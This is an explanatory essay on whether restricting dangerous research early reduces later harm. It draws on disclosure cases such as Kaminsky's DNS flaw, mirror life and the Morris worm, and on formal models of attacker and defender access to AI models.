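# Does restricting dangerous research early reduce later harm?

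## What is early restriction, and how could it help or backfire?

Early restriction means limiting research, or the spread of its results, before the dangerous capability it leads to becomes widespread or causes serious harm. A dangerous capability is knowledge, a tool or an ability of an AI model that lets whoever holds it do serious damage. The limit may be a law, a funder's condition, a journal's decision or a promise among scientists. Governments and researchers have tried early restriction in nuclear physics, cryptography, biology and computer security, and more recently with AI models. Supporters hope to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, the people who would use them to cause harm. Critics reply that attackers get the knowledge anyway, and that restriction hinders defenders, who need it to prevent harm.

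In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was trying to speed up video streaming when he accidentally found a way to subvert the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a web address into the number of the machine hosting the site. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), he wrote a little code to test the method, and it worked. Anyone who knew it could send people to a forged copy of their bank's website or intercept their e-mail. Kaminsky could continue the research privately, publish it, tell a few people who might be able to fix the problem, or drop the subject and hope nobody else noticed the flaw.

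Kaminsky told a few people about the flaw, starting with Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most widely used DNS software. Vixie asked him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. In March, government experts and engineers from companies including Cisco and Microsoft met in secret at Microsoft's campus. Some had flown in without knowing what the flaw was. They agreed on a fix and released it simultaneously on July 8, because attackers often study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days.

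The secret lasted 13 days. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and one, Halvar Flake, thought silence would do more harm and posted a guess about the flaw. A full explanation then appeared on a security firm's website, and readers copied it before the firm could take it down. CircleID (2008) dates the leak to July 21, the publication of attack code to July 23 and the first reports of possible attacks to July 28. When Kaminsky gave his talk on August 6, he said that 70 percent of Fortune 500 companies had installed the patch, but that 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers were still open to attack.

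Kaminsky found a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. It was unusual because it lay in the design of DNS rather than in one company's product. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability or makes it much harder to use. The DNS patch did the latter, raising the number of attempts an attacker needed from tens of thousands to billions. A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, so the danger continues long after its release. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not know about, or that attackers were using before anyone disclosed it, so the vendor has had zero days to prepare. Kaminsky followed what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public after an agreed time. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes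 the technical details at once, whether or not a patch exists.

Researchers in other fields face the same choice. Mirror life is a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, and natural defences might fail against it. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt took his concerns to a single colleague, David Relman, in February 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman was troubled too. ZME Science reported that Kate Adamala, who had been working towards mirror cells, stopped and helped to publish a warning. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took an approach closer to Kaminsky's when they announced weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption but withheld their methods.

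### The forms restriction takes

Restrictions differ in what they act on.

- A ban on the work: legislators have tried to outlaw cloning and stem-cell research, though *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that researchers easily got round the clumsier attempts.
- A funding pause: in 2014 the US government stopped paying for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which could make viruses such as influenza more dangerous.
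- A limit on publication: in 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on H5N1 bird flu.
- A limit on access: an AI company can let people use a model over the internet, under conditions, while keeping the model itself on its own servers.
- A law against owning tools: in 2007 Germany made it an offence to produce, obtain or pass on software whose purpose is computer crime.

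A ban or funding pause acts before the knowledge exists. By the time a journal cuts a methods section, several people already know the methods, perhaps along with their students and reviewers. Limits on access come later still, but they can be much narrower. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than at whole fields of science. Its list for AI-assisted research includes identity checks, logs, screening by suppliers of materials, and human approval of high-risk experiments. Only some of these restrictions need a law. The halt on mirror life is voluntary, and Think Global Health reports that it covers all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, as far as the scientists behind the warning know.

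### From restriction to harm

Any of these measures can reduce harm only if it limits attackers more than it weakens defenders.

A funding pause may not stop the work, because it binds only people who depend on the funder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that publicly funded science is nonetheless among the easier things to control, because agencies already review proposals and attach conditions, and because the researchers tend to belong to small networks whose members know one another. Public agencies' decisions also put moral pressure on privately funded laboratories. The mirror-life halt had the further advantage that nobody was close to success, and a distant prospect is easier to give up than a working product with customers. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology 10 to 30 years away.

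Attackers may have a substitute for restricted knowledge, meaning another route to the same capability, such as theft, a rival's release or their own research. Flake prepared for his guess about the DNS flaw by reading basic material that included the German Wikipedia entry. Security researchers use the term rediscovery for a second party independently finding what a first has kept secret, and the value of secrecy depends heavily on how often this happens. Sometimes attackers already have the knowledge. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how posts on public platforms end up as sources in AI search results, defends its own publication partly on the ground that manipulators can already buy the know-how, though it withholds the working templates. That defense comes from researchers who were judging their own paper and had reason to want it published.

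At its best, a restriction gives defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability and attackers do not. Secrecy helped Kaminsky's group, which had several months to prepare a patch, but it made the patch harder for network administrators to install. They had 13 days before the leak, and they had to decide whether to alter a system their whole organisation depended on without knowing what the change was for. The patch also failed to work properly with some corporate firewalls, and many administrators complained that they could not weigh the risk of patching against the risk of waiting.

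The value of delaying research depends partly on whether anyone can repair the harm once the knowledge is out. For most software, the harm can be repaired, though slowly and incompletely, and a two-year delay can be worth very little if a patch would have followed within weeks anyway. The harm from mirror bacteria may be irreparable. Scientists who warned about them considered countermeasures, including mirror viruses that would infect the bacteria, but one of the scientists, John Glass, told Scientific American that none seemed good enough to save the biosphere (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). When no remedy exists, a two-year delay can be worth a great deal if one might be found in that time.

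### The case for acting early

The argument for early restriction is that people can't unlearn a catastrophic finding once a scientist publishes it, whereas a funder who pauses harmless research loses some years of results but can lift the pause. If the harm is also irreversible, a small chance of preventing it can justify giving up a lot of research, and proof of the danger may not come until the disaster happens.

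The usual terms for this worry come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that nuclear fission could be used to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared team needs, and a demonstration that the bomb works shows rivals that their effort will not be wasted. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because pointing out the most dangerous ones saves an attacker from having to search for them.

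A journal that removes the methods from a paper addresses the data hazard, but the paper still shows that the work can be done. Only restricting the work itself before it succeeds keeps rivals from learning this. Bostrom also argues that if a country's secrets leak faster the further ahead it is, a country with a comfortable military lead may gain little by inventing the next weapon, because its rivals will soon have it too and both sides will be more dangerous.

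Attention hazard also makes restriction harder. A public warning can show attackers where to look, and Bostrom notes that an adversary may infer from a clumsy attempt at suppression that the secret is valuable. His paper catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he does not claim that these hazards usually justify secrecy. He thinks the best response in many cases is to ignore the hazard.

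### The case against

Restricting research on attacks also partly restricts defence, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can patch it, and an engineer who has never seen an exploit work will struggle to judge whether a defence against it holds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) makes this argument for publishing its findings. The study found that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could bring people with little bioscience training up to expert level or beyond on computer-based biology tasks. The paper acknowledges that reporting this creates an attention hazard, but argues that concealing it would impede work on training, governance and access controls. It leaves out operational detail.

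Adamala stopped because she took the danger seriously, but the people one would most like to stop are the least likely to follow her. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports the geneticist George Church's remark that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work on mirror biology. If he is right, the voluntary halt removes the careful researchers while a mischievous person can still use what they published, but that is also a reason to publish no more of it.

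Restriction also has political drawbacks. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, relays the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people inside a culture of secrecy gain status and power from it, which gives them a motive to judge publication dangerous. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restricting access to AI concentrates power and that broad access may speed the discovery of countermeasures. It still favours graded access over full openness, because AI systems that generate new knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible.

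One way to take both cases seriously is to consider the order in which technologies arrive. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues develop Bostrom's idea that governments and funders should consider how one technology can reduce the risk of another, and influence their relative timing accordingly. Their precedent is climate policy, where governments have favoured low-emission technologies over polluting ones. Applied to dangerous research, the principle would speed up vaccines, detection and patching and slow the work that makes them necessary. It is harder to apply when the protective technology grows out of the dangerous one. If an antidote can only come from studying the poison, slowing that study also delays the antidote, and once the poison exists, every further delay leaves people unprotected for longer.

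### Acting before the evidence is in

Early restriction also means deciding while little is known. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that while a technology is young enough to control, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Mirror life fits this description well. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well, and he doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. Settling his disagreement with Glass by experiment would require making mirror bacteria.

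Collingridge advised keeping decisions correctable by holding several technical options open, avoiding dependence on any one of them, and continuing to look for errors. That favours restrictions which are easy to lift. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds, because a new technology often does harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and regulators can then act early with some confidence. Risks from research itself are harder to handle because the means of control are strong but knowledge of the danger is very weak.

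The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### The missing comparison

More time does not fully solve the shortage of evidence, because nobody can observe the harm that would have followed the other choice. If a government pauses some research and no disaster follows, the pause may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers early work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and particle colliders that a few experts feared might destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the dangers, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. Careful management would explain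 that outcome, but so would a reckless gamble that happened to succeed.

Kaminsky's secret raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. Reports of possible attacks came a week after the leak, which suggests that secrecy had held attackers back. But someone may have been exploiting the flaw unnoticed before then. Nobody knows how many more administrators would have installed the patch by July 21 if they had known on July 8 what it fixed.

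Researchers can't directly observe the harm that a restriction prevented or the defences that restricted researchers would have built. They rely instead on partial comparisons, such as attacks before and after a disclosure, flaws that stayed secret and similar flaws that did not, or countries with and without a law. Most of these comparisons are weakened by people's tendency to restrict what they already believe to be most dangerous, so a restricted field may see more harm than an open one even where the restriction helped.

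## When does dangerous knowledge help attackers more than defenders?

Some researchers have tried to work out beforehand which knowledge favours attackers, rather than comparing outcomes afterwards. The legal scholar Peter Swire started from two slogans that give opposite advice about secrecy, each used by experts in their own field. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system is weak if its safety depends on hiding how it works. Military officers say that loose lips sink ships, meaning that revealing information helps the enemy.

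Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, separates the help a disclosure gives attackers from the help it gives defenders. A map of a minefield is very useful to an invading army, but the army that laid the mines would learn little by publishing it. Publishing the code of a widely used program helps attackers less, because they can discover much of the same information themselves, and it lets outside programmers find and repair flaws. Swire's scheme also covers disclosures that help both sides a lot, which he calls information sharing, and facts already so public that repeating them helps neither.

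How much secrecy helps a defender depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Hidden mines harm the first soldiers to cross a field, so finding them by trial and error is disastrous. Someone attacking a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption algorithm can probe it thousands of times with almost no effort or expense and learn from each failure, so hiding the design helps the defender little. According to Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post on Swire's paper, secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless". Developers also have a commercial reason to disclose information. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft, Swire pointed out that other system owners won't trust a program, or know how to run it, unless its developer reveals a good deal about the code.

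Swire saw a need for some secrecy in computing, since passwords and private keys have to stay secret however open the rest of the system is. He also thought it mattered how defenders are organised. An army can tell its soldiers where the mines are and order them to keep clear, whereas a software company can't reach every user without attackers hearing too, and it can't order anyone to install a patch. Kaminsky's DNS secret fell between these cases, since he could privately brief the few vendors who wrote the patch but not the thousands of administrators who had to install it.

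### What tips the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks Swire's two effects into factors that a researcher can try to assess before publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If they would, publication does less damage. Researchers sometimes add that a rival group will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe think this should not count, because every group would publish if they all reasoned that way. They want each researcher to consider what the whole field should decide.

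Attackers also have to be able to apply what they read. Some publications contain everything a reader needs to do harm, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of practice. Even purely defensive work can help an attacker, because knowing how a detection system is designed makes it easier to evade.

Defenders, like attackers, may already have the knowledge or may be unable to use it. A published warning is most useful when it reveals one of many hidden weak points in a system. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders probably know about it already.

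Defenders then need a fix, which many dangers don't have. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out as an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with viruses such as HIV, which had no vaccine when they wrote, and with nuclear weapons. The blueprint of a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

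Even when a fix exists, it has to reach the people at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing such a flaw was normal, but locks can't be updated overnight the way software can.

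Publication gives the most help to attackers who can apply a result but could not have discovered it. Experts with large budgets would have found the result themselves, and people with no relevant skill can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of capability the "Goldilocks zone".

Which attackers benefit most depends on what the researcher releases. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Working code helps weaker groups, because strong ones could rebuild it from the paper, and a fully trained AI model helps people who can't afford the computing power to train their own. With ready-made exploit code, almost anyone can attack. Publishing a paper but withholding its code therefore mainly hinders unskilled attackers and does very little to stop a capable state.

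### Why AI may not follow software

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Both sides had borrowed their arguments from software security. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, published it, arguing that malicious people could easily make their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students who copied GPT-2 thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, and one of them noted that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

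Shevlane and Dafoe warned against applying these conclusions to AI, because AI is often used to exploit weaknesses in social life, which are much harder to patch than code. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People rely on a familiar voice to tell who is speaking, and it would be disruptive for everyone to stop.

Some researchers hoped that software could detect AI-generated material. Grover's team found that filtering out the articles their detector caught left ones that were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of those. A detector for fake voices would have to monitor ordinary calls, and it would sometimes mistake real voices for fake ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that the companies best placed to defend against AI misuse, such as Facebook, depended on outsiders' publications, because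 these companies employed many AI researchers.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm. Their main argument is strongest for AI systems that imitate people. When an AI model instead finds flaws in software, programmers can patch them in the usual way, although a model that finds hundreds at once may leave them with more patches than they can test and install.

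### How long to keep a flaw secret

For flaws that a vendor can patch, the practical choice is how long to wait before telling the public. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a public body that sets the delay and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. The vendor has to spend more to produce a patch quickly, but a slower patch leads to greater losses for its customers because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. Since the vendor bears only part of those losses, without a deadline it will tend to patch later than is best for society as a whole.

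A deadline for publishing a software flaw gives the vendor a reason to hurry, since customers without a patch become easy targets once the details are public. If the deadline is too short, the details come out before the patch, and attackers can exploit people who can't yet protect themselves. But too long a deadline lets the vendor take its time while the risk grows that someone else will find the flaw, so the best delay lies between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy.

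Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the software industry settled on a 90-day delay before publishing a flaw, with a possible 30-day extension. They add that the delay protects people only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before attackers find it, and users install the patch faster than attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold because it makes finding flaws and writing exploits cheaper and faster.

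In Canann's model in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure is the best policy only when attackers can search for zero-days at little cost. These attackers will strike whether or not the vendor discloses the flaw, so disclosure gives them less new information. It still helps users if enough of them install the patch.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

These models concern a single flaw, whereas *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a whole AI model that both attackers and defenders could use. The company that made it can control access or release it with open weights, which lets anyone download the model's parameters and leaves the company unable to recall them. If the company withholds the model, both groups look for a substitute.

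Suppose sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a constant rate of λ_S a year and defenders at λ_D. At a constant rate λ, the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

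To compare the groups over the long run, Commey discounts future access at a rate ρ, so that a year of access counts for less the further away it is. A group that obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible waits gives

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

This total rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give each group 2.86, so restriction delays both groups but delays defenders more.

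Commey also calculates how much release adds to a group's expected capability by time t. Under restriction, the group has a substitute by then with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises that probability to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). If q is the capability's usefulness to the group, release adds q × e^(−λt) to its expected capability. The table gives the results after one year when q is 1 for everyone. It includes low-skill attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute.

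| Group | Rate of finding a substitute, per year | Chance of having one after a year of restriction | Expected capability added by release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Low-skill attackers | near 0 | near 0 | nearly 1 |

Releasing the model helps low-skill attackers about twice as much as it helps defenders. Sophisticated attackers also gain, though less than defenders do. The effect on harm depends on what each group does with its gain.

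Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders use it as it causes when sophisticated attackers do. The defenders' extra gain is then worth 0.11 of a unit. If low-skill attackers do even a ninth as much harm with each unit as sophisticated attackers, they cancel out that gain. Commey also counts the harm that persists because nobody can recall the weights.

Under other assumptions, release can help attackers more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, release adds 0.82 to the attackers after one year and 0.22 to the defenders. Even with the original rates, attackers gain more from release if the capability is at least 29 percent more useful to them than to defenders. A hostile state may already have an equivalent model. In that case, restriction would not deprive the state's own attackers of the capability,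 so the case for restriction has to rest on other attackers and on lasting harm.

Commey then compared four policies in a fuller model that includes these costs and the wider benefits of access. Under the illustrative settings, the best policy was to give selected defenders the AI model first and release it to everyone later. Releasing it immediately with built-in safeguards was a close second. Sophisticated users can remove these safeguards, but they may still deter casual misuse. Permanent control came third, and release with few safeguards came last.

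The ranking of the policies depended on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 percent, the defenders-first policy in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent, and release with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, permanent control ranked first in 32.3 percent, almost as often as immediate release with safeguards. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right.

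Nobody has measured the rates that all this depends on. Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. That suggests open-weight substitutes are arriving quickly, but it does not show how long a particular criminal group or hospital would take to start using one.

### Letting defenders go first

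A defenders-first period gives defenders a head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the selected defenders finish at a rate of μ a year and the period lasts τ years. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers have no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from 0 to τ gives the chance of success:

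μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders would beat attackers with no deadline, and the bracket reduces it to account for the deadline. If defenders need six months on average, μ is 2. With λ_S at 0.95 and a six-month period, the chance of success is about 0.52.

Extending the period to a full year raises the chance to 0.64, and extending it indefinitely raises it only to 0.68. Keeping the period at half a year but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.74. In this example, spending money to help defenders test and install protection does more good than adding months of secrecy. Commey's own illustrative value for μ is slightly higher, at 2.5, which gives a chance of 0.60 for half a year. In a much less favourable case, with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ_S = 4), the chance is only 0.11 even with a full year of exclusive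 access.

Landolt and colleagues give firmer support to releasing AI models to defenders first, using a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company chooses how many weeks the defender will have a new model to itself. The defender then races to patch a few software flaws before the attacker exploits them. The race lasts up to 48 weeks, and each side attempts one step a week. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each side's chance of completing a step depends on the AI model it has.

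One set of estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, implies that an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the average time to an exploit rises to almost 12 weeks, and the defender usually finishes first.

The game's solutions follow the same pattern. When both sides always have the same model, replacing the older GPT-4o with Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender hardly better off. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone lowers the frequency to 0.26. Withholding it from both sides gives the defender no such advantage, because each keeps the older model. Once the company counts the cost of delay, its best choice is to give the defender 24 weeks of early access. Landolt and colleagues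 see this as a rationale for programmes such as Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview.

The result relies heavily on the assumption that attackers stay one model behind for the whole period, with nobody stealing the new model, leaking it or releasing a rival to it. In Commey's terms, λ_S, the rate at which attackers find a substitute, is zero until the public release. If the rate were 0.95 a year, attackers would have about a 35 percent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days.

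The weekly chances of success are also estimates, made by an AI model, GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and judged the evidence from benchmarks. When Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates, a defenders-first release remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of their simulations, depending on which model was new. The figure of 168 days also depends on what delay costs a company. They had no data on this cost, so they chose a value from the range in which the best period is neither zero nor the full 48 weeks.

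They also assume that the defender can see how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. They attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of tasks, but judging by their numbers, this seems to be only part of the reason. With GPT-4o, the attacker needs about 39 weeks to produce an exploit and the defender needs about 35 to ship a patch. The attacker becomes faster than the defender with later models because, by these estimates, AI has improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches.

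### When one group is enough

In both models, a single company makes the decision, but several groups may hold the same dangerous finding, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes publication too likely even when everyone means well.

Suppose 20 groups have the same finding, which would do more harm than good if it became public, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With five groups, it would be 23 percent. For N groups that each have a probability of error p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

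Bostrom and his co-authors compare this "unilateralist's curse" to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Even if the average judgement of the 20 groups is sound, the most optimistic group decides what happens.

They propose that each group give weight to the others' views before acting. The groups could vote, for instance, and the losers could respect the result while still disagreeing. In the example, a majority vote would go wrong only if at least 11 groups made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

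Real groups read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their errors are not independent. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 5 percent however many groups there were, and a vote would not reduce it. Most real cases probably fall between 5 and 64 percent.

The same arithmetic can also count against restriction. If any one of 20 reviewers can block a useful paper, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as another form of the unilateralist's curse.

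Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who defied their peers have done a lot of good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most others with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures. A blog post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the other side and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

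Each group that might publish gives attackers another possible source of a substitute. If 20 groups each publish at a rate of 0.05 a year, their combined rate is 1 a year, slightly more than Commey's 0.95 for all routes combined. But publication reaches defenders on the same day, which Commey's model can't represent because it treats attackers' and defenders' waits as independent. Kaminsky's secret ended with a published explanation that attackers and administrators could both read.

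## What happened when malware research and hacking tools were restricted?

Computer viruses were an early test of whom a restriction delays. In November 1983, Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote a program that copied itself into other programs. His adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes five tests he ran on a shared Unix computer with the administrators' consent. He hid the virus in a new utility, announced the utility on the system's bulletin board and let other people run it. He gained full control of the system within an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The virus did no damage, and Cohen removed it from the files afterwards.

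The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the machine. The ban also stopped defensive work Cohen had planned, including a log that could track a spreading virus and tests of stronger passwords. Elsewhere, he negotiated for months and was refused. One security officer would not read his proposals, and managers would not let him study old activity logs even with the private details removed.

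In August 1984, Cohen got permission to measure how people shared programs on another Unix system. This gave the site information about its users that the sites that refused him did not get about theirs. He found that a small number of "social" users accounted for most of the sharing, and some of their names surprised the main administrator. He estimated that simple changes in procedure, such as administrators not using their privileged accounts for everyday work, would slow a virus by several orders of magnitude without making the system less useful.

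The refusals probably did little to keep viruses from attackers. Hobbyists had written self-copying programs for Apple II computers by 1981. Cohen reports that a novice working alone wrote a prototype for one type of system in 20 hours. He also warned about viruses at two security conferences in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A University Professor's 'Startling' Experiments Began It All*. Cohen argued that a ban on experiments stops only people who would obey it. He had an interest in saying so, but the novice's prototype supports his argument.

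### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the internet and copied itself so often that it overloaded the computers it reached. One of the flaws it used was already known. In the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), Mark Eichin of MIT wrote that several people had reported the flaw to the University of California, Berkeley, which maintained the software, but that Berkeley had left it in the next release. One MIT group had switched off the dangerous feature on its own machines, but this would have been harder for the many sites that did not have the source code.

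An informal network of university programmers largely cleared the worm within 48 hours. Berkeley posted its first fix on public message boards early the next morning. Many sites had cut off e-mail to keep the worm out, but it kept spreading by other routes, and the sites lost touch with the people working on fixes. A warning posted from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site, received its first patch only on Thursday evening and struggled to decide which of several conflicting fixes to trust.

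About a week after the attack, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, asked Purdue University to remove its files on the worm from public access, and Purdue agreed. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist there, told the Los Angeles Times (*Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of 'Virus' Program*) that both sides feared someone might use the source code to build a more dangerous worm. But hundreds of copies of the worm were already in circulation, and he called trying to control the information "a losing battle". He also thought administrators had a good reason to want the code, because they needed to check that they had closed every hole.

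Other teams published their findings. Donn Seeley of the University of Utah described the program in *A Tour of the Worm*, and Spafford wrote a technical report, *The Internet Worm Incident*. Even the Center's proceedings, dated November 14, included Eichin's routine-by-routine description. Purdue's silence therefore did little to hinder defenders, and it can't have held skilled attackers back for long either. Withholding working code may still have hindered unskilled imitators.

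After the attack, more than 75 researchers and administrators met on November 8 and called for a coordination centre and a response team. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which gave people a place to report problems and get fixes. In 1990, a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

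### Virus writers in Bulgaria

American caution did not restrain programmers in Sofia. By about 1991, Bulgarians had written some 160 known viruses. The country had trained many young programmers but had little paid work for them, and copying Western software was close to state policy. No Bulgarian law made it a crime to write or release a virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* profiled the most destructive of these virus writers, drawing on Vesselin Bontchev, who had run an antivirus laboratory in Sofia.

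Only a few Bulgarian viruses spread widely abroad, but John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, blamed them for about 10 percent of infections in the United States. If he was roughly right, restraint in one country did not protect it from another country's programmers, and a Bulgarian law could have prevented no more than about 10 percent of American infections.

A bulletin board in Sofia offered its users about 300 viruses, with source code for many of them. To get access, newcomers had to contribute a virus the board did not have, and writing one was usually easier than finding one. Viruses also travelled into Bulgaria this way. A few weeks after someone uploaded a virus written in California, it turned up at the Technical University of Sofia.

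Published source code helped imitators. By then, four viruses whose code had become public had led to more than a hundred variants, about a fifth of all known viruses. Yet Bontchev considered easy access to information the least important cause of Bulgaria's virus problem, because most Bulgarian viruses were original and their writers could work out the methods themselves. For example, programmers in Bulgaria and Israel independently wrote viruses that could hide all signs of an infected file at almost the same time. Bontchev wanted a law against writing and deliberately spreading viruses, but he opposed a ban on possessing them because antivirus researchers had to exchange samples.

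### Did prosecution deter virus writers?

In 1995 a court sentenced Christopher Pile, a virus writer who called himself the Black Baron, to 18 months in prison under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. US police arrested David Smith in 1999 over Melissa, a virus that spread by e-mail. In *Virus Writers*, Gordon (2000) looked for signs that such cases had changed anything.

The number of new viruses that antivirus experts reported in circulation each month did not obviously drop after prominent arrests and trials. The figures were noisy, though, and without the prosecutions the number might have risen faster. Gordon also asked people in the virus-writing scene and antivirus researchers whether the arrest in the Smith case had affected the scene. All 11 respondents from the scene said it had not. Of the 16 antivirus researchers, eight said it had, seven said it had not and one was unsure. Bontchev,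 one of the eight, said that many active virus writers had "retired", but he expected the effect to wear off.

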